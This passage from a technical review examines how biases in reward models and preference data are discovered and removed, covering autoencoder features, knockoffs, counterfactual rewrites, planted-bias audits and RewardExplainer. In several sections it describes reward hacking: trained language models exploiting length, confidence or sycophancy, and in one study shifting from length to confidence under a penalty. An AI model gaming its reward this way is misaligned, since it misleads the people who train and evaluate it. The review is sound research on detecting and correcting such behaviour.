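The main text reports an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general, but the detailed results report it for the narrower pattern shown here. To the precision reported, every held-out response with that pattern was the chosen one. The odds ratio would be infinite if there were no counterexamples, so 161 probably comes from a small-sample correction. The pattern also may not be a bias, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer.

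Longer responses tend to be rejected in both the focus and ties subsets, the opposite of the usual length bias. In the focus subset, 82% of responses over 300 words are rejected, compared with about 42% of shorter ones. Ravuru and Srivastava say that this recovers the known link between length and reward, but a reward model that favoured length would do worse on these subsets.

Testing on held-out data doesn't catch every accidental correlation. In the ties subset, responses that named one of the Harry Potter school houses were more likely to be chosen, with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava dismiss this as noise tied to one topic. The correlation may have passed the held-out test because they split the data by label, apparently without keeping all the responses to one prompt together, so the same question could appear in both parts. Holding out whole prompts would prevent this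 overlap.

The empty result for precise instructions has several possible explanations. The subset may have no surface pattern that separates chosen from rejected responses, or it may have one that a line of code can't express, such as an overconfident tone. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they can't tell these two apart. GPT-4o may also have failed to propose the right pattern, or there may have been too few responses to confirm it. If only one of the 95 candidates were real, it would need a p-value of about 0.05% or lower to be confirmed, and the 65-to-35 preference for lists in the earlier example would miss that threshold.

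### Companion features and knockoffs

Suppose annotators always pick the longer answer and ignore headings, and the answer with headings is longer in 80% of pairs. Annotators will then pick the answer with headings 80% of the time. Among pairs of equal length, they will pick it only half the time, so controlling for length shows that headings don't drive the preference. Movva and colleagues' regressions control for length, but not for the other discovered features.

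*UNMASK* has a similar weakness. When several patterns occur in one example, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. For toxicity detection on the online comments, all ten patterns passed when removed together, but one failed for BERT in a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a method called knockoffs, which deals with chance findings and companion features together. For each feature, it creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but was generated without using the labels. A single regression then predicts the labels from all the features and all the copies. Each feature gets the statistic

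W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

If a feature adds nothing to what the others already reveal about the label, its copy is just as likely to get the larger weight, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones are above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

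and keeps the features above it. This limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%.

Enkhbayar tested this on whether film-review sentences were positive or negative, using the 512 most active features of an autoencoder trained on a small language model. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features (25.2%) passed. At most 11 features must have scored below −0.158, since 12 would have pushed the ratio just over 10%.

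The paper concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious, but the method doesn't show that. A feature can fail the test because the sample is small or because another feature carries the same information. The 10% guarantee also depends on the copies having the right distribution. They come from a normal distribution, but an autoencoder feature is exactly zero on many inputs, and one of the strongest here was active only 5% of the time. The experiment used one model, one layer and one random seed, and it tested for association, not causation.

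Knockoffs would suit the 32 features that Movva and colleagues found, because all of them could be tested together in one regression. Nobody seems to have published an attempt at this. But knockoffs would control only for what the autoencoder had captured. If annotators responded to accuracy and the embeddings didn't encode it, a feature that is merely correlated with accuracy could still be selected.

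### Features that change from run to run

A feature can pass all of these tests and still be missing when someone retrains the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. Those with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs.

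In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature had a close match in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often, and removing them did little damage to the autoencoder's reconstructions, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

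Stability also depends on how many features the autoencoder allows to be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with a limit of 64, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. It also reports that a single run was enough to predict fairly well which features would be stable.

An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of the representation but divided it differently. The earlier example of accuracy and length had the same ambiguity. In such cases, a developer can trust that something in that region predicts preferences, but can't be sure that it is the named feature.

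This instability matters because many reward model biases concern surface form, such as punctuation or stock phrases, and the unstable features were more often about surface form than the stable ones. Explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. These autoencoders are far larger than the 32-feature ones that Movva and colleagues use, so the percentages may not carry over. Small autoencoders take little compute to train, so a developer could train 20 and report how many contain each feature.

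### What else a rewrite changes

*RewardExplainer* and Wang and colleagues' search both use counterfactual pairs to test whether a reward model relies on a feature, but rewriting a response to change one feature often changes others too. For example, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos when it rewrites text, whatever the instruction.

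They show the consequences with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start differently. One review that started with a vowel scored −7.6 before rewriting and −5.6 after. Simply comparing the scores would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

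Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o removes the feature, then puts it back, and the effect is

r(x, version with the feature put back) − r(x, version with the feature removed)

GPT-4o rewrote both versions, so neither has typos. Both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Across the whole experiment, the estimate from one rewrite got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

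Rewriting responses twice gave a much smaller estimate of length's effect on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Training on *OffsetBias* data also seemed to reduce a reward model's length bias by less than a plain comparison suggested, and it may have led the model to penalise complexity. These estimates depend on what GPT-4o adds when it lengthens a response, since extra detail and padding could have different effects.

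The side effects cancel only if GPT-4o makes the same incidental changes whether it is adding or removing the feature, and those changes affect the score by the same amount either way. Correcting typos plausibly meets both conditions, but the change in length that comes with flattery doesn't. Adding a compliment makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter, so the final comparison still mixes flattery with length. A developer could control for length by adding a neutral sentence as long as the compliment to the version without it.

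Someone also has to check that the two versions are equally good, and a judge model that shares the reward model's bias will get this wrong. Suppose the judge favours lists and approves only the pairs it rates as equal. The prose versions in those pairs will tend to be slightly better than the list versions, which offsets the judge's preference. A reward model with the same bias will also score the pairs as equal and appear unbiased. A judge from a different model family may help, but not if both families learned to favour lists. People can check a sample, or the test can use questions with known answers.

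### Planted biases

These tests can expose false discoveries, but they can't show how many biases a method misses. To estimate that, researchers need to know some of the biases beforehand, usually by planting them.

Few experiments check discovered features against known biases in preference data. Findeis and colleagues did so only on small artificial datasets, and Wang and colleagues used planted biases to test only the first step of their search. *UNMASK* reports a related check on online comments that people had already labelled for eight demographic identities, which can act as shortcuts in detecting toxicity. Without using those labels, the method found patterns for six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female". A list of the ten words most associated with toxicity found none.

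Planted-bias tests are more developed for language models themselves. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models trained to have a bias involving race, gender or age, which an automated auditor then tries to identify. A judge model scores the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5. The auditor did best on race and worst on age, so success at identifying one planted bias doesn't reliably predict success with another.

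Access to a model's internals didn't always help the auditor. For one model with a race bias, access raised the auditor's score from 3.44 to 4.44, because the auditor identified the specific problem of doses that were too low rather than just unsafe medical advice. For one model with an age bias, the auditor scored at least 3 in every attempt without internal access, but 1 in every attempt when it could steer the model's activations.

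The scoring rule also affects how successful a method looks. *Distill to Detect* (2026) counts a detection only if the auditor names the exact preference that was planted, such as a liking for owls, so "the model seems to like animals" counts as a failure. This standard also suits reward models, because a developer can't do much with the finding that a reward model "prefers a certain style".

No published experiment seems to have planted a range of biases in preference labels and counted how many a complete discovery method finds. One could take an existing dataset, choose 30 features and change enough labels that ten of them win 55% of the time, ten win 60% and ten win 70%. If the method found nine of the ten strongest biases but only two of the ten weakest, a developer would know that an empty result makes a strong bias unlikely but is little evidence against weak ones. These detection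 rates could be too optimistic, because researchers can plant only the biases they think of, and those may be easier to find than the rest. Running the method on shuffled labels would measure false alarms, because every preference it reported would be false.

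## Do discovered biases lead to better reward models, and at what cost?

Suppose a developer has discovered that annotators prefer lists, confirmed that the reward model does too, and decided that this is a bias. The reward model won't improve until the developer changes its data, internals or training. Say the data include 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response is a list, and annotators preferred the list in 670 of them.

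The developer could swap the winner in 170 of the pairs that lists won, making the count 500 to 500. Movva and colleagues' swaps on LMArena worked well, but the original labels there favoured unsafe answers. Lists sometimes win because they are better, and swapping those labels trains the reward model to prefer the worse answer.

Dropping 340 of the pairs that lists won leaves 330 wins each for lists and prose. This adds no false labels, but it discards a third of the pairs and any information in them about accuracy or tone. The developer could instead keep every pair and add counterfactual ones, by rewriting a losing prose answer as a list and recording that it still lost.

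Editing the reward model avoids retraining. *SteerRM* (2026) starts with pairs of responses that differ in format, finds the sparse autoencoder features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores new text. The method starts from a known type of bias, but developers could use the description of a discovered bias to write the pairs. *SparseRM* builds a small reward model on 256 features that are active at different rates in preferred and rejected responses. This selection rule would keep a feature for lists, but a developer could delete it before training the final layer.

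The developer could also use the discovered feature as a bias label for methods like DIR, which remove a bias effectively but need a label for it on every pair.

### A discovered feature as the bias label

Movva and colleagues' autoencoder gives every pair a value for every feature. A developer could turn those values into labels for DIR as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on the preference data, describe its 32 features and check the descriptions.
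2. Decide which features are biases. Suppose there are ten.
3. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's and run the result through the autoencoder. The order matters, because Movva and colleagues shuffle the two responses, so the sign of their values doesn't show whether the winner had the feature.
4. For each bias, set b to 1 if the chosen response shows the feature more and to 0 if the rejected one does. Leave b blank if the value is zero.
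5. Train the reward model with one classifier and one weight per bias, averaging each leak over the pairs that have a label for that bias:

 Bradley-Terry loss + λ₁ · leak₁ + … + λ₁₀ · leak₁₀

6. Test the result on counterfactual pairs for each of the ten biases.

Leaving some labels blank in step 4 is a change to DIR, which labels every pair. DIR's classifier could treat "neither" as a third category, but the reward model would then be trained to remove information about whether the responses differ in format at all, and that information isn't a bias.

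Rare features would be a problem because each batch would contain too few labelled pairs for a stable estimate of the leak. Li and colleagues train on batches of 128 pairs. The contrast between prose and lists appeared in 16% of Community Alignment pairs, which would give about 20 labelled pairs per batch, but a feature in 2% of pairs would give only two or three.

The labels might also be wrong in ways the developer can't see, because the autoencoder's descriptions matched its values only loosely. DIR removes whatever the label tracks, so if a feature described as "uses a list" also responds to technical content, the reward model will get worse at judging technical answers. A judge model could label the pairs from the description instead, but the reason for using the autoencoder's values was to avoid that work.

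Nobody seems to have published a test of this combination. The closest work is *BiasReducer* (2026), which trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on the same difference in hidden states that DIR uses. However, it assigns one coordinate to each attribute on a predefined list that includes length, sycophancy and confidence. It uses extra supervision to tie each coordinate to its attribute, because a sparse decomposition doesn't by itself determine which coordinate represents which attribute.

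The method Ng and colleagues propose could also use a discovered feature as its stand-in for a bias, but it too would remove any quality that correlates with the feature.

### From discovery to debiasing in one pipeline

*RewardExplainer* (Jingyi He, Nier Wu and colleagues, September 2026) adds counterfactual pairs. It is the fullest attempt so far to go from discovering biases to debiasing a reward model. The explainer is a language model that is given two responses, told which one the reward model scored higher, and asked to describe behaviours that might account for the difference.

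Each reward model has its own explainer, trained in two stages. First, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs and the explainer learns to imitate them. Next, the explainer produces four sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs. Another language model tests each explanation by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removing that behaviour from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests over ones that didn't.

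The second stage raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, measured on 300 new pairs scored by the reward model FsfairX. GPT-4o's share was 36%. But any change in the right direction counts as a pass, so about 25% of explanations would pass both tests if the edits moved scores at random. Passing on a single pair is therefore weak evidence.

The edits can also change more than intended. In one published example, the user asks why cattle can fly, and the original response confusingly suggests that they have wings. To make the response more direct, the rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. Much of that rise may have come from giving the correct answer rather than from being more direct.

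To find biases, the researchers sample 50 pairs for each reward model and have the explainer describe them. They keep an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice on that pair and the explanation passed both tests. GPT-5.5 then merges the remaining explanations and filters them. For RM-Mistral-7B this gave six biases:

| Bias | What the reward model overrates |
|---|---|
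| Verbosity padding | The same content at greater length |
| Polished prestige style | Formal or technical wording that makes an answer sound expert |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeating the user's own details back to them |
| Scope broadening | Related topics that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Stronger wording than the content justifies |
| Quantified uncertainty | Precise-looking confidence figures |

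Requiring disagreement with people is sensible because it stops the method from reporting every good behaviour as a bias, but it leaves very little data. If the reward model disagreed with people on 15 of the 50 pairs, the whole list of biases would be based on those 15, and a bias that affects 2% of such pairs would be missing from the sample about three times out of four.

The discoveries are also less independent of earlier lists than they seem. GPT-4o's instructions for the first stage give unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as examples of shortcuts, and three of the six biases closely match these examples. About a fifth of the explainer's training pairs come from collections chosen because they contain examples of reward hacking, including one by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

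To debias a reward model, the researchers take 500 Skywork pairs per bias and have GPT-4o add the bias to each rejected response. A second GPT-4o call checks that the chosen response is still better and that only the rewritten one shows the bias. For RM-Mistral-7B, six biases would give 3,000 rewrites, of which 775 passed this check and a length limit. The researchers fine-tune the reward model on the remaining pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. The baseline is another copy fine-tuned on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

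RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial tricks mislead a reward model, and JudgeBench tests its general ability to pick the better answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | with debiasing pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
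| RM-Mistral-7B | none | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | with debiasing pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | none | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | with debiasing pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced between 60% and 71% of the improvement, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. JudgeBiasBench gives stronger evidence for debiasing, which beat ordinary pairs by 5.3 and 4.4 points for the two older reward models. For Skywork, which started out best, the leads were 0.4 and 0.3 points, small enough to be chance.

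It is unclear whether the gains come from removing the discovered biases. Most of the six biases concern style, yet RM-Mistral-7B did slightly worse than the baseline on the two RewardHackBench categories for surface features and style. Its lead came from the categories for broken reasoning, sycophancy and off-topic answers. The debiasing pairs may instead have trained it to give more weight to content. The researchers don't report how strongly the reward model favoured each of the six biases before and after training, which would have helped to settle this.

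They also didn't run the same pipeline on familiar biases such as length, lists and jargon. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that this kind of training data can help, but not that anyone needed to discover the biases first. Lai and colleagues' training experiment with BiasScope also lacks this comparison.

### Letting people edit what a model has inferred

In RewardExplainer, GPT-5.5 makes the final decision about what counts as a bias. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz et al., July 2026) instead lets people correct what a preference model has inferred about them. Its method first finds named dimensions for a kind of choice, such as humour or emotional depth for films, and then estimates how much weight a person gives to each.

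After each choice, the person sees three statements about what it implies, for example that they love suspense. One version lets them confirm or remove each statement. Another lets them move it along a five-level scale. The model then finds the weights θ that minimise

− Σ log P(recorded choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the second keeps the weights small. In the third term, θ̄ is the set of weights inferred from the person's replies, and μ controls how much those replies influence the model relative to the choices.

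Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, making 20 choices each. Without any editing, a model limited to ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one limited to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of a model that used the ten directions along which the options vary most, so making the dimensions readable didn't reduce accuracy.

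Editing had a smaller and less consistent effect:

| | Further gain, dilemmas (points) | Further gain, films (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Editing helped most when the model had few choices to learn from, and its advantage shrank as the number of choices grew. It is therefore less promising for a reward model trained on 80,000 pairs than for a model of one person's taste.

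People preferred the edited summaries of their preferences in every condition, including the one where editing didn't improve predictions. So when developers ask reviewers whether a discovered bias looks right, the reviewers may endorse a description that is no more accurate than the alternative.

Neither experiment involved chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues did find dimensions for those, but they overlapped much more than the dimensions for dilemmas, films and wines. On a scale where 1 means fully independent, they averaged 0.54, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for the other three domains. If someone lowered the weight on "structure", the model might also lose some information about how much they like "clarity".

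Even so, this kind of editing could help with the question of values that preference data leave open. For example, someone who picked several long answers could tell the model that length didn't matter to them. Nobody has yet tested whether such feedback would improve a reward model.

### What discovery costs

One argument for discovery is that it saves labelling. The calculation depends on how the developer uses the judge model:

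| Task | Judge model calls |
|---|---|
| Label 80,000 pairs for 10 bias types, one at a time | 800,000 |
| Label 80,000 pairs for 10 bias types, all in one call | 80,000 |
| Check 32 discovered descriptions on 300 pairs each | 9,600 |
| The same, with five candidate descriptions per feature | 48,000 |

After the check, the autoencoder can score every pair with almost no compute. Discovery takes 9,600 calls if one description is tested per feature, and a judge model takes 800,000, or 83 times as many, if it answers one question per call. Testing five candidate descriptions per feature, as Movva and colleagues do, raises the discovery figure to 48,000. Asking the judge ten questions about a pair in one call reduces its figure to 80,000 longer calls, though it may answer less carefully.

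The developer could also have the judge label 5,000 pairs for all ten biases and train a small classifier to label the rest. That takes 50,000 judgements, about as many calls as the autoencoder needs, so saving judge calls is a weak reason to prefer discovery. The stronger reason is that it may find biases nobody would have asked the judge about.

The table also leaves out several costs:

- **Embeddings.** The 80,000 pairs contain 160,000 responses, each of which needs an embedding. This is cheap compared with judge calls.
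- **Human review.** Someone has to decide which of the 32 features are biases. If a reviewer reads 20 pairs per feature and spends two minutes on each, that takes about 21 hours, and several reviewers may disagree.
- **Causal tests.** Ten biases with 100 questions each and two rewrites per question require 2,000 rewrites. If three people judge every pair, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, that adds 3,000 human judgements.
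- **Retraining.** DIR adds only a small classifier per bias, and Li and colleagues report that its training cost isn't prohibitive. But the developer has to choose the weights, and trying three values for each of ten weights in every combination would take 59,049 training runs. In practice the developer would have to use one shared weight or tune them one by one.
- **Repetition.** As the language model changes, its responses may show features that were absent from the original pairs. The old autoencoder can't name them, so the developer has to train a new one and check its descriptions again.

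Searching the reward model starts with training a RewardExplainer model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, which takes about three and a half hours on one A100 graphics processor. Testing that model's explanations takes much more work. With four samples per pair, and assuming three explanations per sample, 4,000 pairs give 48,000 explanations. Each needs one call to locate the behaviour and two to rewrite the text, so testing them all could take 144,000 calls for one reward model. Merging duplicates and discarding unsuitable explanations would lower that figure.

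### Removing many biases at once

A developer who discovers 30 biases may not be able to remove them all safely. DIR removed even two biases, length and sycophancy, less completely together than separately.

Removing biases from a reward model can also remove signals of quality. Suppose quality has a correlation of 0.2 with each of ten biases, and the biases are uncorrelated with one another. Each bias accounts for 4% of the variation in quality, so removing everything that one bias predicts does little harm, but together the ten account for 40%. Real biases overlap, which would reduce the loss, but a developer who checks one bias at a time could still miss the combined effect.

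To illustrate the quantified-uncertainty bias, *RewardExplainer* uses a question about a model whose expected accuracy is around 70%, with a variation of about 2 points between runs. A good answer might well include the range "68% to 72%". Training on pairs in which the response with a confidence figure always loses could teach the reward model to penalise that answer too.

Removing style from preference data may leave little behind. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a small adapter on UltraFeedback that could change a language model only by strengthening or weakening its autoencoder features. The adapter reduced a 2-billion-parameter model's preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Cancelling its changes to style features raised the loss to 5.12, while cancelling its changes to features for ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. Some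 of that style is probably bias and some makes answers easier to read, but the loss can't distinguish between them.

The adapter also reduced a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems from 76% to zero. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features needed to satisfy the preferences are entangled with those needed for maths. The evidence is mixed, because ordinary preference training left the larger model's maths intact but ruined the smaller model's. Ferrao and colleagues edited language models, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

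Removing one bias can also strengthen others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one, each averaged over four training runs.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
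| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and the test detected no change in sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit length moved to confidence, perhaps because a length penalty discourages hedging. However, the increase in confidence is small, and some of the lost accuracy may be a direct result of shorter answers. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have missed both the increase in confidence and the loss of accuracy, and judged the penalty a success.

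They also found that sycophantic responses can be shorter. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophancy in such cases.

### Better benchmark scores and better language models

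Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark that scores a reward model on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction improved the language model, shifted the problem to another bias, or removed something useful. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response.

This is because the result of training depends on the starting model as well as the reward. The proof constructs four starting models and uses the same reward model, correction and benchmark for each. The benchmark scores are identical, but the correction helps some starting models and harms others.

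They also prove that a different kind of test is sufficient. The developer trains one language model with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then compares the quality of their responses and how often each of the other biases appears. Instead of full training, the developer can use each reward model to pick the best of several drafts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The result covers only the biases the developer measures, so discovery could help by suggesting what else to track, even if nobody trains on its findings.

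Few studies meet this standard. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing biases. Twelve showed that the trained language model improved but didn't report enough about other biases, and 13 didn't measure the language model's true quality. In the other five, true quality fell in at least one setting.

Two groups, Shinoda and colleagues and Li and colleagues, also trained language models, but both started from biases they had already named. When Shinoda and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to label the training data, the resulting models wrote longer answers with more bold text and paragraph breaks. Their intervention on neurons largely prevented this in the examples they published. They suggest that it may also reduce biases they didn't target, but leave that for future work.

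Li and colleagues also added DIR's leak term to DPO, to reduce length bias without a separate reward model. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 64.9% to 66.0% for one language model and from 53.3% to 60.1% for another. On open-ended questions, however, a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to the starting models' only 49.1% and 45.3% of the time. Those rates were higher than ordinary DPO's, but they show that accuracy can rise while judged preference falls.

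Most of the evidence on discovered biases is about reward models, not the language models trained with them. The tests in *RewardExplainer* all use fixed sets of responses, as did Movva and colleagues' test of their relabelled data. Lai and colleagues trained language models on BiasScope's findings but tested them as judges, not as chatbots. *SparseRM* improved language models by using autoencoder features to filter their training data, but the filtering wasn't meant to remove a bias.

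A convincing test would train three language models from the same starting point. The first would use an ordinary reward model, the second a reward model without the familiar biases, and the third a reward model without the familiar or the discovered biases. If people preferred the third model's answers to the second's, and the third model was no less accurate, this would show that removing the discovered biases helped beyond removing the familiar ones.
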